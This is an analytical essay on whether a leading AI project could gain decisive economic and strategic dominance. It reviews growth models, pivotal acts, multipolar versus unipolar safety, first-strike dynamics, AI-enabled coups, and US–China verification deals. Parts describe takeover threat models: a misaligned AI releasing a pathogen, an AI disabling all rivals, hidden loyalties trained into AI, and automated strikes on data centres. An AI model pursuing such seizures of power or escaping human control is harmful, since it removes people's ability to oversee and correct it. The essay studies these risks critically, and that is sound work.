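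He expects a lot of copying because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its services where those resources are. Its AI might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. The first robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. If several American companies were competing for the work, their German customers might keep most of the profit.

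Each sale also teaches the buyer's country something about the technology, which shrinks the lead of the seller's country but does the seller little harm. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many deals that would make its own companies richer. Davidson can imagine this effort coming from either a small faction that had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the state, or a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it tried hard enough, but doesn't know whether it would.

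Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments under Davidson's post. He argued that engineers who reverse-engineer a foreign product work at human speed, so if the leader's economy is moving 100 times as fast as normal, their copy will be obsolete before they finish it. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would do the secret work and hardly any people would know the secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

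Davidson replied that copying should speed up along with invention, since the copiers would also have AI and would start with more clues. The two then realised that Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence and followers without it, while Davidson was imagining China six months behind and European companies buying AI from both China and the leading country.

Davidson conceded that a six-month lead could be huge during a software intelligence explosion, perhaps like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much more intelligent and thinking four times as fast. But he expected software progress to slow down eventually, after which the followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed many years to build up its robot factories, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo thought the factories would grow so quickly that the leader would already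 have more than half of world output by then.

They also disagreed about the German robots. Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonisers had built mines, railways and factories on other people's land without making the inhabitants powerful. Davidson accepted that the analogy was chilling but noted that the German government could tax anything produced on its territory.

The argument depends on whether followers would get comparable AI before the leader's factories outgrew theirs. In 2026 followers are usually months behind and can buy access to the leader's models. How fast a robot economy could double is much less certain, and the table above shows how much depends on it.

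### Precedent and permanence

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might later split, with a majority of its members leaving the rest behind. Anyone invited to join therefore has some reason to refuse, like the conspirators in Bostrom's example. Davidson doesn't find this objection very persuasive, because allies might share an ideology and so not want to split, and a national government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

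If growth were confined to Earth, economic dominance might still be temporary, because the leader's growth would eventually reach a limit and the followers could catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy falls on Earth, and a leader might claim much of the rest. If it had 90 per cent of world output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, it could keep its position indefinitely. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources by reaching them first.

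### One company against the world

This would be harder for a company than for a country. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals.

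It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour but very few of its factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on capital would never catch up, so it would need machines that could build more machines like themselves.

Suppose the company has $1 trillion worth of such machines, and a rival will match its AI in nine months. If the machines double in number every month, they will be worth $512 trillion by then, more than everything the rest of the world owns. Davidson expected a doubling time of about one year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Starting with $10 trillion, it would still need to double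 its machines about every seven weeks to pass $400 trillion in nine months.

In a later addition to the essay, Davidson wrote that he had based his estimate on the wrong AI. The company would be using AI from just after a software intelligence explosion. That AI would be far more capable than the first AGI and might design machines that reproduce much faster. He now thinks the scenario is more plausible.

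The revision makes monthly doubling more plausible, but the company still has to complete almost nine doublings before its monopoly ends. It also has to find land, electricity and minerals for more factories than the rest of the world has, and Davidson notes that its own government would have strong national security reasons to step in. A company does have one advantage over a country, because its managers can refuse to make sales that would help others copy its technology.

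### RAND's model of a widening gap

In Davidson's equation, the leader's growth depends only on its own size, and he discusses copying afterwards, outside the equation. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts growth and copying into one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's advantage until followers cannot contest it. This does not necessarily let the leader coerce anyone, because coercion depends on other things, such as nuclear deterrence.

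The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AGI that can do any work a person can. It tracks three gaps between them:

- T, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- D, the deployment gap, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- H, the hardware gap, is how much more equipment the leader has to run AI on, including chips, data centres and power.

Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so adding two gaps means multiplying two ratios. If a leader with plenty of hardware and investment is ahead twofold in technology and twofold in deployment, its income is four times the follower's.

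The leader starts with a temporary advantage in all three areas, lasting between 3 and 24 months. Once that has faded, the gaps change as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

- Yearly change in T = aT + β × (the smaller of D and H)
- Yearly change in D = ρT − dD − τ(D − H), where the last term applies only if D is larger than H
- Yearly change in H = μY − hH, where Y is the income gap

The leader learns from using its AI (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Imitation and market saturation shrink the gaps in deployment and hardware (d and h). A hardware shortage limits deployment (τ).

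The most important number is a. If it is negative, copying closes the technology gap faster than the leader's better AI widens it. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap grows faster as it widens. At 0.14, it doubles every five years. The gap is the logarithm of the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after five years and sixteenfold after ten.

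The leader can pull away even when a is negative. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when βρ is greater than d|a|. Suppose a is −0.2 and d is 0.2, so d|a| is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gap widens. Sytsma calls the loop between using AI and improving it a "development flywheel".

If hardware is scarce, the leader must reinvest its income fast enough to widen the income gap, which requires βμ to exceed (h − μ) times the size of a. With a at −0.2, h at 0.2 and β at 0.9, a very strong learning effect, the gap closes at Sytsma's lowest value for μ, 0.003. That value corresponds roughly to what the world now spends on cloud infrastructure, a few tenths of a per cent of output. The gap widens at the highest value, 0.1, which represents a wartime effort that takes 10 per cent of output. A shortage of chips can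 therefore protect a rich leader, because the follower can't afford to build as much. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't stop it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. In about 20 per cent of the runs the two blocs converged. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

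A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but had almost no effect on how many runs converged. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one. In this model, whether a lead grows depends on whether the feedback is stronger than the copying, not on the size of the initial lead.

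Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive value of *a*, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached the gap through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the development flywheel alone.

Sytsma then let the follower fight back once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and slows its construction of hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each strategy, at its strongest, prevented a hundredfold gap.

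| Strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5 per cent | 92.8 per cent |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8 per cent | 19.3 per cent |

Acting earlier helped. When the follower used strong denial while the gap was still small, it prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the explosion cases.

### How much the assumptions decide

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for the parameter *a*, so they are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from the range between −0.30 and 0.50, which made about 62.5 per cent of the draws positive. A footnote explains that a positive value always satisfies the condition for divergence, which means about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were bound to diverge.

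The results depend heavily on whether *a* is positive or negative. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which *a* was negative, more than half converged and only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78 per cent of the runs in which *a* was positive. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought there was a one-in-ten chance that *a* is positive would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time, instead of half the time.

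The top of the range is also partly guesswork. Sytsma began with an estimate that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied the rest. This gives a maximum of slightly more than 0.5. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the maximum would be about 0.2.

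The model also holds the parameter *a* constant for 20 years. If *a* is 0.50, a 10 per cent technology lead would grow into a ratio more than 900 digits long. No real process could sustain that growth, and a software intelligence explosion might reach its limits within a year or two. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the leader's advantage would end up very large but finite. A hundredfold gap might still be possible, but the model can't show how likely it would be after a short burst of progress.

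Denial is weak against an explosion for a similar reason. The strongest version lowers a by 0.06, so it can make a positive value negative only if that value was below 0.06. Such values make up 12 per cent of the positive range, close to the 11.5 per cent of cases in which denial worked. Denial would probably have done much better if Sytsma had assumed it to be twice as powerful. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs, and it assumes that the follower controls something the leader needs. In 2026, however, the leader, the United States, is the main country denying chips to China.

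Sytsma further assumes that the leader's AI works reliably and stays under human control, which leaves out the main danger in the first-mover argument.

The conditions for divergence are more useful than the percentages. They involve things governments could measure, such as how fast the leader is turning income into data centres and how much its AI improves through use. They also show that a lead could grow without an intelligence explosion if a country put a wartime share of its output into AI hardware.

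### The pace of organisations

Davidson and Sytsma both describe economies that can put better AI to work quickly. Sytsma based the rate at which deployment gaps close on smartphone adoption, which rose from 10 to 50 per cent in four years. But buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a factory.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They don't treat such limits as fixed, and want to find out whether trials could safely be made faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers.

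Two of them had described AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, as a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity or the internet. The newer essay calls AI transformative and predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. It also treats the automation of AI research by AI as a serious possibility, though Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. This is evidence against fully automated research at the time of the tests, but not against the large speed-ups that companies report when people and AI work together.

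If organisations change slowly, a short lead in AI gives an economy much less of an advantage. In Davidson's terms, the leader's economy doubles too slowly for its lead to matter. Suppose two countries each need ten years to reorganise their industries around advanced AI. A seven-month lead is only about 6 per cent of that time, and the follower could have equally good models long before the leader finishes reorganising.

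Slow change would hold followers back as well, and some countries would change faster than others. If one country needed five years and another needed 15, the faster one would finish ten years earlier, a gap far longer than any measured lead in AI models. The country that gained from this gap might not be the one that built the best AI. Anthropic, for example, worries that China could adopt slightly weaker models faster than the United States.

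A leader could avoid some of these delays by starting new companies designed around AI instead of waiting for old ones to change. New companies would not have to retrain managers or replace old computer systems, but they would still need building permits, connections to the power grid, customers and, for medicines, clinical trials. A government that wanted its country to dominate could waive many of these requirements, but a company acting alone could not.

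## Whether a safe outcome needs a single dominant project

Aligning one superintelligence does not stop another project from building a dangerous one later. Premise 4 is that only a project with a decisive strategic advantage can prevent this. Alternatively, many powerful AIs might keep one another in check, or governments might agree on limits and enforce them.

### Local and global solutions

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a safety method local if it affects one AI and global if it covers every AI that anyone might build. Alignment is local, and so is confining an AI to a sealed computer. A local method becomes global only if something spreads it, such as an international agreement or a first AI that becomes the only power in the world. They sort global solutions into four groups:

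- **No AI.** Governments ban advanced AI or cut off something it needs, such as chip factories.
- **One AI.** The first superintelligence prevents anyone from creating another.
- **Many AIs.** A network of AIs polices itself and stops any member that tries to take over.
- **Humans inside AI.** People enhance their own minds or become part of the AI systems.

The first-mover argument relies on the "one AI" solution, for which Turchin and colleagues offer some historical support. Scientists on the Manhattan Project studied beforehand whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later programmes took less care. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian scientists dropped explosives while assembling their first device. The first project might therefore have the best people and take the most care. This is thin evidence, and the Manhattan Project's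 own bombs destroyed two cities. Turchin and colleagues also warn that planning to take over the world with the first AI gives people a reason to weaponize AI.

Turchin and colleagues think a United Nations agency able to stop AI projects quickly would need cyber weapons, or possibly nuclear ones, and would amount to a world government. If they are right, enforcing a ban would require somebody with overwhelming power, just as a dominant AI would.

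A project that reaches AGI first but does nothing to stop its rivals gains only a temporary lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of racing what good it does to get there first and then let the others catch up.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's answer is a pivotal act, a single action by an AI project that permanently removes the danger from other AI projects. The original definition, quoted in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, more broadly covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that this would stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, whereas efforts to improve public debate would not. He chose a frightening example because he wanted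 to be frank about how much force a pivotal act might take.

*We should think about the pivotal act again* points out that burning the chips once would not be enough, because people could make more. One commenter argued that every government would treat the project as an enemy, so its AI would have to be able to defeat all their armed forces. The project would then have to govern, or control the people who did, to stop countries from rebuilding the factories. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned superintelligence, yet much of the appeal of a pivotal act was that a more limited AI could carry it out.

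Other commenters suggested gentler acts, such as using the project's AI to create fast digital copies of its best thinkers, who could watch AI research worldwide and step in before anyone built something dangerous. This would destroy less property, but one group would still be policing everyone else indefinitely. The claim that a dominant project can stop all others is therefore plausible only if the project keeps its dominance and continues to use it.

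In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch objects both to shutting down every other AGI project by force and to planning to do so. He argues that the plan itself harms the organisation that adopts it. The preparations take years, during which other laboratories and governments will become afraid. They may then hurry, hide their work or try to stop the project first, so a project that began carefully could make everyone else take more risks.

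In the discussion under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a commenter named John argued that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. He thought a project that aimed to act alone was more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after its rivals reacted, but gave no calculation. Critch answered that John was still judging the act separately from the preparations for it. Another commenter doubted that such plans would speed up a race that already had so many causes. A third proposed that nobody should start a company to commit a pivotal act, but that a good team that found itself able to commit one should do so.

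Much of the dispute was about whether governments would ever act. Critch expected AI companies to demonstrate alarming abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation. Yudkowsky challenged him to first get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. He thought that would be vastly simpler. A commenter who had made the same comparison conceded about a year later that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research, though there was still no ban.

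In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed instead spreading the work over many people and institutions. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. His questions show that Critch's proposal also depends on force, but not that a single AI project has to wield it. If several states shared control, each could object to a mistaken or abusive use, which nobody could do against a project that had already defeated every army.

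### One aligned AI among ten

A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one superintelligent power, and a multipolar outcome is one shaped by several. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that a multipolar outcome would be safer for humanity. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, so with only one AI, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. With many AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition, as small states do in world politics.

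Suppose there are ten AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 per cent. Whether people would then be safe depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect them.

| What safety requires | Each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned | Each AI has a 90 per cent chance |
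|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten aligned | 65 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| At least five aligned | 0.2 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| All ten aligned | One in ten billion | 35 per cent |
| Any of these, if all ten succeed or fail together | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |

Whether one power is safer than several depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Ten AIs are much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everybody, but much more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can ruin everything, even when each is 90 per cent likely to be aligned. Whether defence is easier probably varies with the weapon. Kokotajlo, for instance, said in the 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he thinks attack may beat defence in biological warfare.

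The bottom row is important because AI companies copy one another's methods and train models on one another's outputs. If they all rely on the same alignment technique and it has a hidden flaw, all their systems may fail together, in which case ten AIs are no safer than one. If there is an even chance that the ten are all aligned or all misaligned, and otherwise their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one aligned AI is about 38 per cent.

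Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that even if many of the AIs were aligned, long wars among them could kill bystanders. They accept that a high enough risk of such wars could make it safer to gamble on a single AI.

### Copying a strategy and shooting first

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that people with aligned AI can copy any plan by which a misaligned AI with similar resources could gain lasting influence. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could use the same strategy first. If this holds for AI, aligned AIs that start with 90 per cent of the world's chips, money and factories should end up with roughly 90 per cent of the influence. People would need most of the resources and aligned AI about as capable as the misaligned kind, but nobody would need a decisive advantage.

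In the example with ten equally powerful AIs, a single aligned one would keep about a tenth of the influence. That might be enough to keep people alive, but it would leave most of the future to AIs with other goals.

The main objection is that the best strategy may be to strike first. A misaligned AI might release a pathogen that kills people but leaves computers unharmed, and people can't copy that plan because it would kill them too. They could copy other kinds of first strike, but an aligned AI that disabled all its rivals before they could act would be committing a pivotal act. A group that refuses to do this has one fewer option than its less scrupulous rivals.

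Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of when attacking first works. The first AI wins if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second AI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days, and the second AI is 15 days behind. The second AI's defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and both survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind and an attack takes only 6 days, the first wins easily. The speed of takeoff makes no difference in this model, as long as takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs.

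The two philosophers prefer several powers to one, but their model often predicts a single winner. In one example, where the lag is months and attacks take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent. They also argue provisionally, from research into computer security, that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defences. When both sides put in little effort, an attacker and a defender will probably find different flaws in a system, and the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. With enough effort, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws.

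In the model, the second AI starts building its defences only after its own takeoff. People could start much earlier, using ordinary engineering and weaker AI, so the first AI would face defences already in place.

### Watchers that watch one another

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the world can't be safe from AGI until it is safe from cyberattacks, because an AGI at large will obey only limits that other systems can enforce. Most of the necessary techniques, such as giving each program access only to what it needs, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. But the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations, so they suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones until the new systems can replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes.

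They also propose a network of automatic monitors that watch one another. The monitors would reveal information to people only when they detected something all parties had agreed in advance was dangerous, and would act together against any monitor that malfunctioned. The designs would be public, and the parties would all switch the system on at the same time so nobody gained an advantage by going first.

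Peterson and colleagues start from the view that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it is far more intelligent than any individual and includes both people and machines. It has no single goal, but voluntary trade and cooperation tend to move it in directions that people like. They doubt that any goal a designer gave to a single AI would clearly serve people better.

Their network would still have what they call an effective monopoly of force, so it would be a kind of global power, though nobody would rule it. It also seems a long way off. Peterson and colleagues note that the world has responded weakly to major cyberattacks, and they expect panic after a serious breach to lead to more spending on familiar methods that don't work. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a similar trade-off for open-weight models, which keep power from concentrating but require strong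 defences against misuse.

### A well-meaning winner

Under Premise 4, the winner gains enormous power, and good intentions at the start don't guarantee that it will govern well. One danger is that a few people inside the project seize power, even if its founders meant well. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson and two colleagues, describes three ways this could become easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the rest of the government then adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

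Kokotajlo sees a major difference between superintelligence and nuclear weapons. A president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, because threatening to bomb the country's own cities would do little to overcome opposition in Congress, but superintelligence would be useful in every kind of political struggle. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for responding to internal power grabs, stolen weights and foreign attacks. The plans for power grabs would be of little use if the people responsible for carrying them out were the ones seizing power.

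Honest mistakes are dangerous too if nobody can correct them. Suppose a winner has to make twenty irreversible decisions, such as what rights digital minds have or who owns space, and has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all twenty right is about 36 per cent. Competing governments also make mistakes, but people can compare the results and move or vote accordingly.

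A winner would also lack legitimacy. Billions of people would have no say in its decisions, and some would resist even good ones. The winner would then have to either give way, which might let a dangerous project continue, or use force against people whose objections were reasonable.

These concerns apply to a milder proposal to merge the leading Western projects into one. Forethought considered it in 2024 and opposed it on balance. A merger would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the race with China. Government help could improve security, but a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. The clearest effect would be to concentrate power further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns that a national project built with today's suppliers might install hidden Chinese back doors in its own data centres, and that moving production to the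 United States would take years.

Keeping the projects separate can also make it harder for any of them to slow down. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a fictional scenario in which companies comply with regulations but keep pushing for more capable AI, because any that slowed down would lose to domestic competitors. One company still keeps its AI's reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability. A single project could pause without losing to a domestic rival, but there would be no other company to show that a safer design was possible.

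### Agreement in place of a winner

If governments could stop dangerous projects together, the first half of premise 4 would be false. The most detailed plan for this is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

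The plan has four principles:

- **Buy time.** Countries forbid rapid intelligence explosions and raise a shared limit on AI capability gradually.
- **Publish the research.** Companies reveal how they train their models. They keep the weights secret, because anyone who obtained them could use them in a hidden project.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power they have built since it began.

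This is almost the reverse of the first-mover strategy, since the deal is meant to let followers catch up. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the deal is appealing because both countries could take the time they need without fearing that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead.

Each side would have to verify where the other's chips are and what those chips are running. Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would then look for existing chips using customer records and data centres' huge electricity demand, and would expect to locate 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would go into licensed data centres, where the other side's inspectors could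 install monitoring equipment. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

In 2019, Turchin and colleagues thought restricting computers would be hard because the world might already contain enough of them to create AI. AI chips are now concentrated in a few very large sites, which makes restrictions look easier to enforce, at least until someone finds a way to train dangerous AI on much less hardware.

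The equipment isn't ready, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that it will take another one to two years, which from July 2026 means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that by November he and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project writes that hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion. If the November forecast is right, inspections could start too late.

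*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, cautiously concludes that verification could make some agreements workable even on pessimistic assumptions, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. Governments could therefore probably agree more easily on how companies train models in data centres than on how armies use them.

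Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that such a system would still require trust. Each side would have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the other side's first declaration of its chips, and believe that inspections were not a cover for spying. He also argues that although monitoring can reveal a violation, it can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal after its leaders or the balance of power have changed.

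### If one party cheats

A government could cheat on a deal by running a hidden project. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the deal without leaving unambiguous evidence. If a hidden project had 1.5 per cent of the chips, there would be about 65 times as much computing power in the open. Astral Codex Ten reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, and the AI Futures Project puts its chance of winning below 10 per cent.

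A low chance of winning might not stop a government from trying. A reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that China would benefit from the deal anyway, because it would slow the United States down. China would then lose little by also running a hidden project. Another reader thought officials would struggle to slow even research done in the open. He imagined an Indian company publishing a harmless-looking method that makes models smarter, and European and American companies copying it before regulators have finished discussing it.

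A government could also break the deal openly, which might be more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson points out that the plan lets computing power grow while it holds software back. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Whoever broke the deal could also use every algorithm the deal had banned.

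As a safeguard, the plan would make each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Davidson doubts that a government would notice a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would want to. The deal works only if the victim of a violation attacks, whereas in nuclear deterrence each side holds back because the other would retaliate. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then might be most of the physical economy. The United States might already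 have copied its model weights elsewhere. China might prefer joining the race to carrying out the punishment, unless its leaders were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be a disaster for everyone.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but an error by the monitoring system could wreck the world economy. He would prefer to start by stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. That would avoid the sudden acceleration, but software is easier to steal or hide than data centres, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand.

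A complete halt would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, proposes forbidding superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It accepts costs to industry and some risk that inspections will leak secrets. The AI Futures Project fears that a long pause would collapse within about a decade. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the project still prefers a halt if the deal looks stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety research.

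One reader of *AI 2040* proposed destroying the factories and chipmaking machines as well, and estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. If the agreement broke down, there would then be time to negotiate another. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as its own plan, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world that had given up the rest.

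All these agreements would let governments stop dangerous projects without a single winner, but they would need lasting political will, which a project with a decisive advantage would not. *AI 2040* relies on that will only for a limited time. Around 2040, once the parties are confident that their AIs are fully aligned, they would give those AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and any attempt at a coup, while people continued to make ordinary policy. This arrangement comes close to the singleton in the first-mover argument, but governments would create it by agreement, after years of testing AI in public view.

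## Whether safety-minded organisations can get there first

Without a deal of this kind between governments, the argument depends on premise 5, that a careful project can be first without becoming less careful. People have been trying to build such a project since the early 2000s, so we can judge the premise by their record.

### A plan on $500,000 a year

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff at the Singularity Institute to decide what to tell its donors. They said their ultimate mission was to ensure that friendly AI "gets built before" the unfriendly kind. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and three of the researchers worked for room, board and $1,500 a month.

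The staff worked on theory, tried to publish papers and looked for recruits, but they were not yet building an AI. They thought building one could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right groundwork and team.

Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI could end humanity and that friendly AI would be enormously valuable if it came first. But he doubted that this team could build it, because he saw no patents or commercial products and few publications outside philosophy. The staff answered that releasing ideas useful for building AGI might help a careless project. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software, which would earn money and show whether the team was any good. A project that hides its best work to avoid helping rivals gives outsiders little reason to believe it can succeed.

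That May he discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who donated to it, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. The transcript shows disagreement about whether anyone knew enough to start the work (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn compared it to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the steps people thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He also wondered whether the institute's work would matter when so much AI research was happening elsewhere, at companies such as Google and Facebook.

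A year later Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, declined to recommend the institute and set out three objections to its approach:

- **No chance to test.** Suppose the team built an AI it believed to be friendly, and 100 brilliant experts checked the proof. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out first.
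- **Tools and agents.** An agent works out the best action and carries it out. A tool works it out and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would be much safer, and could help people design a safe agent later.
- **A very specific story.** The institute's theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. Karnofsky thought that ordinary AI tools would probably change the world so much beforehand that the theory would be irrelevant.

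He also criticised the organisation harshly, saying it had few impressive endorsements, set itself no tests it could clearly fail, and seemed to believe, without much evidence, that its people were unusually rational. It spent most of its time on blog posts, books and training, and little on AI. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the institute's new director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded much of the criticism of its management. Two former employees had taken the money, and the institute had since won court judgments against both and tightened its controls. He defended the time spent on other activities, arguing that the institute had to build a movement first because a team to build friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians.

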